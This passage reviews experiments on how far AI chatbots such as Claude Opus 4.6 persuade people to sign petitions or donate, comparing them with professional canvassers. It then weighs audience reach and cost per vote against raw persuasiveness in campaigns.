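*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

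The researchers then asked whether the approaches that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was statistically significant. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, with a gain of 16.2 pp, compared with 23.7 pp for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

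These correlations compare conditions, so they don't show that a person's attitudes are unrelated to their actions. They are also imprecise. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. Sampling error in each condition's effect also pulls the correlation towards zero. The result for information is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments and fits the other evidence. How much people said they had learned was strongly related to attitude change (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not to signatures.

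One explanation is that persuasion and mobilisation affect different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures increased mostly among those who did. A supporter who rates a cause at 95 out of 100 can barely rise on the attitude scale but may never have signed a petition. Messages can therefore still lead people to act when their survey ratings can't rise much further.

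The finding also limits what can be inferred about behaviour from the 1.59 pp gain from scale. That gain was measured in attitude experiments, in which supplying facts is the most effective strategy. If larger models persuade better because they supply more or better facts, they might not be better at getting signatures. They might also be better at mobilising people in some way that attitude surveys don't measure. No experiment has measured signatures or donations across models of different sizes with the same post-training.

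The expert contest does compare very different persuaders on a real action. In its fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21 pence per person) compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

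The AI's effect here was about three times the canvassers', compared with not quite twice theirs in the experiment on attitudes. So a better persuader could move the same audience further here too. But the amounts were tiny, and people may give up 21 pence of a bonus they have just received more readily than £20 a month from their own account.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus and asked again, this time without a persuader. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect any more, and the difference between them was 1.4 pp (−2.2 to 5.0). A small effect could still have remained. If the AI's original lead of 14.7 pp had shrunk to 14% of its size, as its effect on attitudes did, it would have been about 2 pp, too small for this follow-up to detect.

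### Getting people into the conversation

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to the AI. A campaign has to find its own audience, and Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that reaching people can matter more than how persuasive the message is. He writes that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, an advert that wins over 1% of a million viewers gains 10,000 supporters, while a chatbot that wins over 10% of the 20,000 people who talk to it gains 2,000.

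Chen and colleagues used the same idea to build a framework on Zaller's two steps, reception and acceptance, and tried to estimate each. Their two experiments estimate acceptance. Among people who took part, a chatbot was about as persuasive as the teacher's video in the first experiment and as real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds in the second.

To test whether people would choose to chat, the researchers bought adverts from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to do so. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. They then ran an advert offering $1 for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Based on their first experiment, the researchers assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points per conversation and compared the cost per vote gained.

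| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chat, Meta advert with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chat, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advert only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect outside the experiment, while the advert would keep 1% of its effect on YouTube. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advert's effect would be 0.7 pp and a vote would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that 100% may be too high for the chatbot, since paid survey participants seemed, from their conversations, more persuadable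 or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

Their estimates of scale are more reliable. If 0.9% of 130 million Americans responded to the advert, about 1.1 million people would have a conversation, and a 5 pp effect would gain about 57,000 votes. Raising the effect to 6 pp with a better model would add about 11,000 votes, while doubling the response rate would add about 57,000. Such a campaign could gain much more from finding willing listeners than from using a larger model.

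None of this is a limit on persuadability, because the 99% who ignored the advert never heard an argument to resist. Low exposure is the part of the sceptics' case that the experiments with AI do not address.

Exposure may also depend on who runs the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A campaign has to pay for each conversation, but the companies that run those chatbots already have an audience, and many users return often enough for the effects of repetition to matter.
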